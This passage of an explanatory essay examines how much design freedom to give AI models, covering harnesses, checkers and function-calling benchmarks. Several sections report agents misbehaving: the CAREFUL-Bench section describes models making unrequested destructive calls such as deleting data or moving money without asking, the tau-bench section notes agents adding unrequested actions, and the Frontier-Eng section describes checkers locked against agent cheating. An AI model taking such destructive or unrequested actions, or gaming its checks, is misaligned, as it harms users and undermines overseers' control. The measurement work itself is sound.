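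The laboratories' public statements also tend to favor this approach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", but adds that no system can yet design its own successor unaided. In November the company was promoting its new models for "the most ambitious, open-ended technical work", according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, which also mentions an operating system built from scratch. Anthropic sells these models, so its advertising is weak evidence of what they can do.

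Whether to drop a restriction depends on what failure costs as well as how often it happens. Out of 100 jobs, let $a$ be the number that the restriction blocks but a free model would have completed, each worth $V$. Let $b$ be the number of bad designs the restriction prevents, each costing $C$. The restriction is worth keeping while

$$bC > aV.$$

With $a = 10$, $V = 1$, $b = 5$ and $C = 20$, the restriction prevents 100 in losses and gives up 10 in benefits, so it should stay. If better models reduce $b$ to 0.4, it prevents only 8 in losses and should go. For a part whose failure could kill someone, $C$ might be 10,000, and the restriction would be worth keeping until bad designs fell below one in 100,000 jobs. The argument from improving models could therefore hold for loudspeaker grilles many years before it does for jet engines.

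It also applies only to restrictions that make up for a model's weaknesses. A rule that a named engineer must sign the drawing settles who is responsible, and a better model doesn't change that. Giving a model more freedom can also require new restrictions. Anthropic notes that code written by an agent needs a sandbox (an isolated environment to run in), resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

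### Anthropic's code and research

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, up from the 80% that The Next Web reported in June. The newer figure comes from a filing that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing; LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, which the headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) describes as productivity.

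Both numbers measure how much code was written and by whom, but not who decided what to build or how much progress the code brought. If Claude wrote 90% of the code without taking any of people's time, and people wrote the rest at their old speed, output would be ten times as high. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the productivity gain at that share would be "much less than 10x" and probably below twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. People also have to check what Claude writes, and by June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

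The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant to whole projects. It reached 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In February it was under 1%. Anthropic explains the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude did the work under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to work by similar models, so the 26% figure deserves some suspicion. The rise is harder to dismiss, provided the raters applied the same standard in both months.

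METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, which is a large effect but far smaller than a factor of 45. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that the pace without AI help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

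Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. This looks like people delegating large parts of a project to a model while continuing to direct it. The period ended before most of the rise to 26%, so this division of decisions may have changed since.

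### Is this just routing with a larger menu?

The fifty-hole program still calls `add_hole`, which an engineer wrote and tested, and takes its cosines from a standard library. A sceptic can therefore argue that the model is still picking trusted tools, only from a longer list. The list would grow further under a proposal by Wang, Mei and colleagues, who want software makers to break their products into "invocable capabilities", small self-contained functions that agents can select and combine as they go.

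The objection is correct that much of the reliability comes from the tools. People wrote every tool in the CodeAct tasks by hand, and each task had one correct answer, so GPT-4's score of 74% shows skill at combining functions rather than at design. The small model that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained could fit a regression and plot the results, but established Python libraries did the mathematics. And if a stress solver is wrong about 3D-printed lattices, calling it in a loop produces more wrong answers. Those who would give the model the whole project can accept all of this, because human engineers also rely on trusted solvers and catalogues of standard parts, and they are still considered designers.

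Supporters of giving the model the whole project can argue that writing a program differs from choosing from a menu, because the design depends on how the functions are arranged. A firm with 20 functions can test each one, but it can't test every sequence of ten calls to them. With repeats allowed, there are $20^{10}$ such sequences, or about ten trillion, even before anyone fills in the numbers. Fifty correct calls to `add_hole` can still leave a plate too weak to use, and testing `add_hole` by itself will never reveal that.

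The model can also add to the available tools. Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for later jobs. A commentary on *Code execution with MCP* (2025) suggests reviewing an agent's new tools before it runs them, then letting agents use the approved ones freely within set boundaries. For example, an engineering firm could let a model write `generate_bracket`, test the function over a range of loads, and only then offer it to everyone as a single call.

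Wang, Mei and colleagues warn that large functions limit flexibility, while very small ones leave the agent with more planning to do. When the model builds a part from small operations such as "extrude it", the firm's tests of each operation are no longer enough to show that the finished part is correct, so someone has to check the part itself.

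## The case that tools and checks matter more than the model's freedom

Engineers who hold the third view start from that last problem, checking the finished part. They think the success of an open design depends mostly on factors outside the model, namely how much the model can learn from each failed attempt and whether a checker can recognise a good result. If they are right, a model with complete freedom and a good checker is safer than a model with a short list of options and no checker. LLM-Modulo, an early system built on this idea, sends plans back to the model until they pass every hard critic.

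### Why a precise error is worth more than a bare failure

The loop has four steps: the model proposes a design, a checker tests it, the model reads the result, and the model revises the design. Take the steel bracket with a leg 50 mm wide and 5 mm thick, and suppose its peak stress must stay below 120 MPa. If the checker returns only "fail", the model has to guess whether the trouble is stress, weight or a hole too near an edge. If it returns "230 MPa at the wall, limit 120 MPa", the model can calculate the repair. Stress falls with the square of thickness, so the leg must be at least

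$$5 \times \sqrt{230/120} \approx 6.9\ \text{mm}$$

thick. A 7 mm leg passes on the second attempt, at 118 MPa.

The advantage of more detailed feedback grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose a design has ten settings with four plausible values each, and only one combination passes. If the checker returns only "pass" or "fail", a model guessing blindly could need $4^{10}$ attempts, just over a million. If the checker identifies the first wrong setting each time, 31 attempts are always enough, because each failure rules out one value. If it identifies every wrong setting, four are enough. The gap is smaller in practice because real models guess much better than this and real settings affect each other.

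Deja (2026), in *tok*, built a checker that identifies the line and element at fault in a plain-text notation for business processes, such as the steps of an interlibrary loan. It caught 98.2% of 1,411 planted faults, against 85.8% for standard tools for the usual XML format. Four language models that had never seen the notation were given a one-page reference and wrote valid documents for 85.7% to 100% of 87 process descriptions. When they worked as agents with a short instruction document and the checker as a tool, the range rose to 97.6% to 100%. The instructions changed along with the tool, so the improvement can't be credited to the checker alone. The same models wrote valid XML for every description, presumably because they knew that format from training, so precise feedback may help most when the format is new to the model. Circuits written as code, as in the language made by the hardware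 company Diode, can produce errors of the same kind.

### One model in several harnesses

The best-known early evidence comes from software repair. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model resolved 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands the researchers designed for a language model. Those commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short, and rejected any edit that broke the program's syntax, returning the error to the model. Without the syntax check, the score was 15%. These scores are very low by 2026 standards, but the model was the same throughout. Deja cites the work as showing that the interface "decides what the same model achieves".

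*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) made a much larger comparison. Its harness, Design Anything, runs visual design projects in which a brief may ask for 24 files that all have to agree, such as renderings, a specification document, a slide deck and a video. The harness keeps the required files, the constraints and the decisions made so far in a "task contract" outside the model. If a file builds on an earlier image, the model can pass that image directly to the image generator, which then doesn't have to reconstruct the object from a new description. Whenever the model stops, a conventional program works out which files are still missing and why, and starts another turn with that list, so the model can't end the job by announcing that it has finished.

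The test had 228 tasks, 12 in each of 19 domains ranging from packaging to architecture. Each comparison kept the language model and the image generator the same and changed the rest of the system. OpenDesign and JarvisHub are design agents, and Codex is OpenAI's programming agent.

| Language model | Harness | Files delivered (%) | Constraints met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Design Anything | 96.6 | 85.0 |
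| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenDesign | 95.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | JarvisHub | 87.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Design Anything | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 98.1 | 78.1 |

A constraint, such as a product's name or width, counts as met only if the right wording appears in every delivered file that needs it. Codex delivered slightly more files than Design Anything but got more of these details wrong, and the gap widened as projects got larger. On projects with 24 files, Codex met 68.9% of constraints and Design Anything met 91.9%. DeepSeek was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol when both ran in Design Anything, but it still met more constraints there than GPT-5.6 Sol did in Codex. Professional designers compared the sets of files without knowing which system had made them, and preferred Design Anything to Codex in 70% of judgments. Its lead over JarvisHub was narrower, at 51% to 37%, with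 the rest ties.

Ren and colleagues removed the task-tracking parts and reran 19 of the 24-file projects with DeepSeek to find out what those parts contribute. One reduced version ended the run when the model stopped, and another answered every stop with a generic instruction to keep working.

| Version | Files delivered (%) | Constraints met (%) | Generation requests per run | Language-model cost per run |
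|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends when the model stops | 73.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 | $0.48 |
| Generic "keep working" | 96.9 | 75.3 | 36.1 | $1.30 |
| Full harness | 96.1 | 90.4 | 24.1 | $0.43 |

Like a bare "fail", the generic instruction doesn't identify the missing files. It got them made, but at three times the cost of the full harness, which lists each one. The full harness also had the task contract, planning tools and an automatic reviewer, so the saving doesn't come from precise messages alone. The program that restarts the model checks only the type and number of files, not the constraints. The rise from 75.3% to 90.4% is therefore probably due more to keeping the brief in front of the model than to any checker, which makes it good evidence for the harness but weaker evidence for checking.

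Another reason for caution is that Ren and colleagues built both the harness and the benchmark. Also, the constraint check matches text, so a drawing of a chair with the right width printed on it passes even if the chair would collapse. One animation brief called for a railway story in which two otters swap matching cases. Design Anything with DeepSeek received credit for all 14 files, although the otters still didn't have their cases back in the last frame.

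### Frontier-Eng: 47 engineering problems with fixed checkers

A simulator can test much more than wording. In April 2026, Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, published 47 engineering tasks, including roof-like trusses, robot controllers, optical components and GPU programs. Each task comes with a working but mediocre solution $x_0$ and a checker that the agent cannot alter, as a protection against cheating. For each candidate $x_t$, the checker returns $v_t$, which is 1 if the design satisfies every hard limit and 0 otherwise, and a score $s_t$. With a budget of $B$ attempts, the agent's result is

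$$s^* = \max_{0 \le t \le B,\; v_t = 1} s_t.$$

In one task the agent has to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible without exceeding limits on voltage, temperature, lithium plating and long-term wear. The agent writes a charging schedule, runs it in the simulator, and revises it. Attempts that break a limit still count against the budget.

These tasks belong to the third level of freedom, altering an existing artefact, because someone has already supplied a working design and decided what counts as better. They show how well the loop improves a design, but not whether a model could have written the requirements missing from the brief.

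Nine models each had 100 attempts per task with OpenEvolve, a search program that keeps a pool of earlier solutions and asks the model to improve on them. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54 out of nine, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63 and GLM-5 at 4.34. But GPT-5.4's result comes from a complete second run, which replaced a first run with an average rank of 5.68. The project's website, Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), lists only the better figure. Because GPT-5.4's average rank changed by about two places between runs, the 0.09 gap between the top two models is meaningless. GPT-5.4 also came last on all three structural tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 came first on two of them.

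Chi and colleagues then tried two models with three search methods. The table gives the median improvement over the starting solution.

| Search method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| AB-MCTS, which explores a tree of attempts | 61.6% | 50.4% |
| OpenEvolve, which evolves a pool of solutions | 73.3% | 58.9% |
| ShinkaEvolve, which evolves solutions with fewer samples | 72.9% | 68.3% |

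OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve performed about equally well with Claude, but ShinkaEvolve was clearly better with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In all six combinations, the median run made at least 89% of its total improvement in the first quarter of its attempts.

To measure where improvement stops, a longer experiment had GPT-OSS-120B make 500 attempts at every task with OpenEvolve. Most improvements came within about 30 attempts, and the median task improved only seven times. The chance of an improvement at attempt $t$ fell roughly as $1/t$, which implies about as many improvements between attempts 50 and 500 as between 5 and 50. The size of the $k$-th improvement fell roughly as $1/k$, so if the first took 10 kg off a tower, the seventh would take off about 1.4 kg. Continuing beyond 50 to 100 attempts gained almost nothing. Some designs may already have been close to the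 best possible, and a stronger model might keep improving for longer.

Starting again didn't help much either. On ten tasks, Chi and colleagues compared a single run of 256 attempts with the same number split into independent runs, keeping the best result. The single run did best. Four runs of 64 attempts reached 99% of its score, and 16 runs of 16 attempts reached 91%. The history of earlier attempts is evidently useful, but a few restarts lower the score only slightly.

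### What different checkers can establish

Checkers differ in how much a pass is worth. The table puts the most certain first.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | The statement, or its description of the computer |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on any other input |
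| Simulator | The design works under the simulated conditions | Loads, materials or physical effects that the simulation leaves out |
| Design-rule check | The layout respects the manufacturer's listed limits | Whether the circuit does its job |
| Human reviewer | An expert looked and found no fault | Anything the expert overlooked |

The ranking is rough in the middle. A design-rule check can measure the gap between two copper tracks exactly, and more reliably than any simulation, but it will pass a board that connects the battery backwards. A human reviewer's verdict is the least certain, but a reviewer can catch the widest range of problems. Someone who has seen brackets rust may ask whether a new one will hang near the sea, even though the brief doesn't mention salt water. An automatic checker won't flag that risk unless someone has already written a rule for it. But reviewers are too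 slow to check each design as the model produces it, because 100 attempts at each of 47 tasks comes to 4,700 designs per model.

Software has the same gap between what people expect and what they have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that bugs that break implicit rules about how a program should behave rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that applies a discount twice doesn't crash.

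### Proofs for 123 software libraries

With a proof checker, a model can have almost unlimited freedom in what it writes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines.

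The project began with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted each fuzz test into a formal statement, and Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they also cover any errors the compiler introduces. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

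Nobody has to read those lines, because the proof checker, Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows. A year earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models because "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense"; the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Attempting a proof was useful even when the property turned out to be false. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

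The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A compression library could meet this guarantee and still return an empty file every time. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, and proved that the code follows the published standard, which was possible because a precise standard already existed.

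In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the library project fits their argument, since the statements to prove came from fuzz tests that people had already written. A firm that wants a bracket has no such starting point, so somebody would first have to define a good bracket precisely enough for a computer to check a design against the definition.

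Even with a perfect checker, agents still need a good harness. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic says the effort succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which so that agents can choose what to prove next. The attempts were not a controlled comparison, and the failed ones supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

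### Is it the harness or the model?

A better model also gets more out of the same harness, so it's hard to say how much each contributes to a result. In *Frontier-Eng*, Claude won more tasks than GPT-OSS-120B with all three search methods, but its lead was 14.4 percentage points with OpenEvolve and only 4.6 with ShinkaEvolve. Switching GPT-OSS-120B from the worst search method to the best added 17.9 points, more than replacing it with Claude did under any method.

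The Design Anything results look better for the harness. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Sol in that harness raised constraint satisfaction by 7.5 points, while switching to it from the best rival harness raised constraint satisfaction by about 15 points with either model. If better models made the harness unnecessary, its advantage should have been much smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rival harnesses were different for the two models, so this is only weak evidence. Properly separating the model's effect from the harness's requires testing several models in several harnesses. BenchCAD, a test of CAD modelling, has scores from two harnesses.

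The third view is weakest where the model rarely proposes anything good. Even LLM-Modulo's exact checker helped GPT-4 little on the puzzles with disguised names.

A weak model also makes an imperfect checker less trustworthy. Suppose a share $g$ of the model's proposals are good and always pass, and the checker wrongly passes a share $f$ of the bad ones. Among the designs that pass, the share that are bad is

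$$\frac{(1-g)f}{g+(1-g)f}.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and a model that is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted designs are bad. If the model is right only once in 100 attempts, about half of the accepted designs are bad. The same simulator could therefore be good enough for one model but too unreliable for another. This assumes that $f$ is the same for both models, which may not be true because a stronger model's mistakes could be harder to catch.

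## How reliably do models choose and call functions?

All three views depend on correct tool calls, whether the model chooses one tool from a short list or makes hundreds of calls while building a part. The common claim that models are already good at this is mostly true of picking a function and filling in its arguments, provided the tools are well documented. Models are noticeably worse at recognising when they shouldn't make a call, and a single overall score can hide this difference.

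### Five errors

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Calling when no call is needed or none fits | The user wants a threaded hole, no function cuts threads, and the model cuts a plain one |
| Choosing the wrong function | The model runs a stress analysis on a slender rod that needs a buckling analysis |
| Giving wrong arguments | The model swaps x and y |
| Calling in the wrong order | The model computes the plate's weight and then cuts the hole |
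| Misreading the result | The tool reports 27 mm to the nearest edge, and the model tells the user the hole is 27 mm wide |

Ordinary software catches some of these errors. A schema check stops a call with a missing argument, and a CAD program won't drill a part that doesn't exist yet. But the call for the plain hole is valid, and checking the calls won't reveal the misread result, because that mistake is in the model's reply.

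### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is the standard test of how well models choose and call functions. It scores a single call without running it (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). A parser turns the call into an abstract syntax tree, which records the function's name, arguments and argument values, and a checker compares that tree with a reference answer. A call to add a hole at x = 50, y = 30 therefore matches whichever coordinate the model writes first. Types must still match, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes, so the text "50" fails where the function expects a number.

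Patil and colleagues report that by 2025 the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score almost perfectly on part of the single-call test and still fail the conversations. In the current version of the leaderboard, conversations count for 30% of the total score and agent tasks, such as web search, count for 40%.

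Conversations need a different checker, because several sequences of calls can be correct. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the checker's code in *CAREFUL-Bench*. The model works on simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. After each user turn, the checker compares the state of the services with the state a reference solution produces. It also checks whether the results the model received include those of the reference solution.

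This checker gives full marks to a model that deletes a file and then recreates it. The user's lines come from a script, so a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete these?" gets no answer and fails the turn. In 322 of the 734 turns in the basic category, the reference solution deletes or overwrites data, contacts other people, moves money or acts on physical equipment, always without asking.

Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the models' calls and added a stricter score. Under that score, a conversation passes only if the model also made no destructive call the user hadn't requested and didn't repeat a write such as a payment. The two scores below are averages over four categories of 200 conversations each, and the last column covers only the basic category.

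| Model | Official score (%) | Stricter score (%) | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model trained for function calling, scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official metric but lower on the stricter one. The test excluded Anthropic's larger models because of a $100 budget, so these results don't show the limits of what models could do in November 2026.

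The unrequested calls are concentrated in conversations where a function the model needs is missing. The stricter rules lower Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 2.5 points in the basic category but by 11 points when a function is missing. Models often call a destructive function instead. This is the threaded-hole mistake with worse consequences. The number of such calls depends heavily on the definition of "destructive". Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 destructive calls by one annotator's labels and 201 by the final labels, although the choice of labels hardly affected the ranking of the models.

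Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who replies to questions, to test whether models would ask permission if someone could answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, but mainly by clarifying what the user wanted. Of the 712 conversations that call for a destructive step, no model completed more than six while confirming every such step with the user. Labelling the dangerous functions with MCP's standard annotations made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested. The prompt didn't tell them to act on the labels, so an explicit rule might work better.

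### τ-bench and the chance of succeeding every time

The company Sierra released τ-bench (tau-bench) in June 2024 to test whole customer-service conversations. A language model plays the customer, and the model under test must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records. The retail version has 115 tasks and 15 tools, and the airline version has 50 tasks and 13 tools, according to *CAST* (2026).

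τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would need a 98.7% success rate on each attempt.

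Programming tests often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This is useful when a good checker can discard the failed attempts. Pass^k suits jobs where each attempt has immediate consequences, such as cancelling a customer's flight.

In practice, testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average this estimate over all tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

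If three of four runs succeed, the estimated pass^2 is 50%, because both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its average is the same but its pass^8 is 90%. A firm can send a known group of hard requests to a person, but it can't do that when failures occur at random.

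Scores from a newer version of the benchmark suggest that real agents fall between these extremes. The first successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), let the customer change the system too, so the agent had to coordinate with the customer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. A task there needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and grading depends only on the final database. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.2 had the best result in March 2026, completing 25.5% of tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a first-try rate of 37.4% would have given about 2% on all four tries, so much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks.

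Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty, because even agents given the documents they needed scored at most about 40% in the March test. Some tasks require several procedures in a certain order, so a model can choose every function correctly and still fail. Many models also took the right actions and then added one nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

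According to Sierra, current models routinely pass more than 80% of the older τ-bench tasks on the first try. Some of the remaining failures came from tasks whose expected actions were wrong, which τ³-bench corrected. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page shows GPT-5.1 leading the airline tasks with 80.0% on 20 November 2026, but OpenRouter uses these tasks to compare the companies that host models, so the score doesn't measure the newest models' ability. The latest successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), has agents build a customer-service agent, which is closer to design than to function calling.

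### Tests on real MCP servers

MCP-Atlas, run by Scale Labs, tests models on real services, which are less tidy than simulated ones. It uses 36 MCP servers, including ones for GitHub, Slack, databases and search engines, with 220 tools in total. Each of its 1,000 tasks takes three to six tool calls. For each task, the model chooses from 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible distractors, mostly from the same servers as the correct tools.

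One task asks for the abstract of a research paper and for details of the user's most successful advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in the wrong data collection, one that seemed to cover only construction companies and their staff. It found nothing and told the user so. GPT-5 queried the right database and reported that three campaigns had tied.

The best scores in October 2026 were 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5, with margins of error of about two points. In February, *MCP-Atlas* (2026) reported a best score of 62.3%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Some of that rise came from changes in the testing. In April, Scale Labs changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and allowed up to 100 calls per task, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 69.8%. That 7.5-point gain with no change in the model supports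 the view that the harness and the judge greatly affect scores.

A language model compares the answer with a list of facts and passes it if it earns at least 75% of the credit, so an answer that gets one fact out of four wrong can still pass.

Scale Labs has also published a breakdown of the older models' failures. The most common failure, at 36%, was making no call when the task needed one. Another 26% came from stopping before the task was finished, 14% from wrong arguments, and 8.5% from drawing a wrong conclusion after correct calls. These models, at least, failed more often because they didn't act or continue than because they got the details of a call wrong.

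The newest models still have trouble noticing when a request is incomplete. HiL-Bench, a Scale Labs test, measures whether agents recognise missing information and ask for it. In October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

### A hardware design tool with 14 functions

The test closest to everyday engineering work is *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, August 2026). It studied a program that engineers use to describe the components of embedded computer systems. Much of the work is repetitive, such as creating a component, adding its ports and connecting it to others. Component names can reveal unreleased products, so companies often can't send them to a commercial model. The study therefore used seven open models that run on a local machine.

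The agents worked with a replica of the program, an MCP server with 14 tools that Liparulo and Pierri built to reproduce its data and rules, such as requiring a port to exist before anything can connect to it. Professional users helped choose the tasks and checked the expected calls. Some tasks needed a single call, and others needed up to five that depended on each other. Other sets of tasks referred back to earlier work ("create sub3 like the others and wire it the same way"), contained heavy misspellings or had no correct call. For example, "Save the component" can't be carried out if nobody has said which component.

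Coverage is the share of expected calls that the agent made successfully, with the right function and all the right arguments. The researchers measured unneeded calls separately:

$$\text{unneeded-call ratio} = \frac{\text{successful calls that the task did not require}}{\text{all successful calls}}.$$

An agent that adds the two ports it was asked for and one it wasn't has full coverage and a ratio of one third. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 no-call tasks the agent handled correctly by making no call.

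| Model | Coverage (%) | Unneeded calls (%) | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.0 | 1.5 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95.8 | 2.1 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.1 | 7.3 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88.0 | 3.6 | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 85.8 | 8.6 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 81.1 | 2.3 | 13 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 | 6.4 | 0 of 20 |

A model that makes nearly all the calls it should can also make calls it shouldn't. GPT-OSS 20B made 95% of the calls it should have made, but it also made calls in 15 of the 20 tasks where it should have made none. Kasnesis and colleagues found the same split in a home-automation test, where small models either operated the wrong device or refused everything.

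The settings around the model mattered almost as much as the model. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 81% coverage to 17% under a poor configuration. Three settings stand out:

- **Prompts.** Laying out the instructions with headings helped most models slightly. Adding worked examples was risky. It cut the average coverage of Gemma 4 31B from 96% to 57% and that of Gemma 4 E4B from 73% to 18%, because both models mostly stopped making calls.
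- **Tool descriptions.** Cutting each description to one sentence saved about 2,000 tokens, but the server then rejected more calls from every model. For Gemma 4 31B, rejections rose from 3.1% to 8.1%.
- **History.** Keeping the record of earlier tasks made little difference to six models when the new task didn't need it. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% coverage to 19%, again mostly through inaction.

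The 99% for Gemma 4 31B is somewhat inflated. It comes from the best of many configurations, chosen on the same tasks that produced the score. The researchers also restored the correct state after each task, so a mistake in one task couldn't affect the next. The unneeded-call ratio counts a superfluous label and a wrong connection equally, although the wrong connection could ruin the design. The real program may also behave differently from the replica. Even so, the result strongly supports the common claim for cases where an engineer has already decided what to build and the model only has to enter it.

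### Tools with missing instructions

In the hardware study, every tool had an accurate description. OpaqueToolsBench, by Hallinan and colleagues, tests models without that help. In one part, the researchers took simple Berkeley problems with two to four functions each and replaced the functions' names with meaningless ones. GPT-5 solved 95% of the problems with full documentation. When it had a description of what each function did but no information about the arguments, it solved none, because it kept calling the functions without arguments.

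Practice recovered most of the lost performance. The researchers let the agent try the functions, and a second model read the results and rewrote the documentation. After fewer than three rounds on average, GPT-5 solved 86% of the tasks. Error messages are useful for this because they show the model directly what was missing.

Learning which tool gives better answers is much harder. In another test, the agent plays chess by choosing one of three engines each turn, with the same interface but different strengths. With accurate descriptions, GPT-5 picked the strongest engine every time. Without them, it picked the strongest 25% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random, and learning from games raised this only to 29%. All three engines return legal moves, so no error message reveals which are weaker. An engineer with two stress solvers, one valid only for small deflections, has the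 same problem. Both return a plausible number, so the documentation has to include that limit.

### What happens when there are hundreds of tools

Adding tools makes the choice harder and fills the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes a setup of five common servers with 58 tools between them. The tool descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Accuracy starts to fall once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded, according to Anthropic's documentation.

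Tool search loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them. At the start, the model sees a search function and perhaps three to five frequently used tools. If it searches for "buckling", for example, the harness adds the full descriptions of the few tools that match, and the model then calls one. In Anthropic's example, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Tzolov (2025), in *Smart Tool Selection*, reported token savings of 34% to 64% with the same method in Spring AI, a programming framework.

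Tool search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's.

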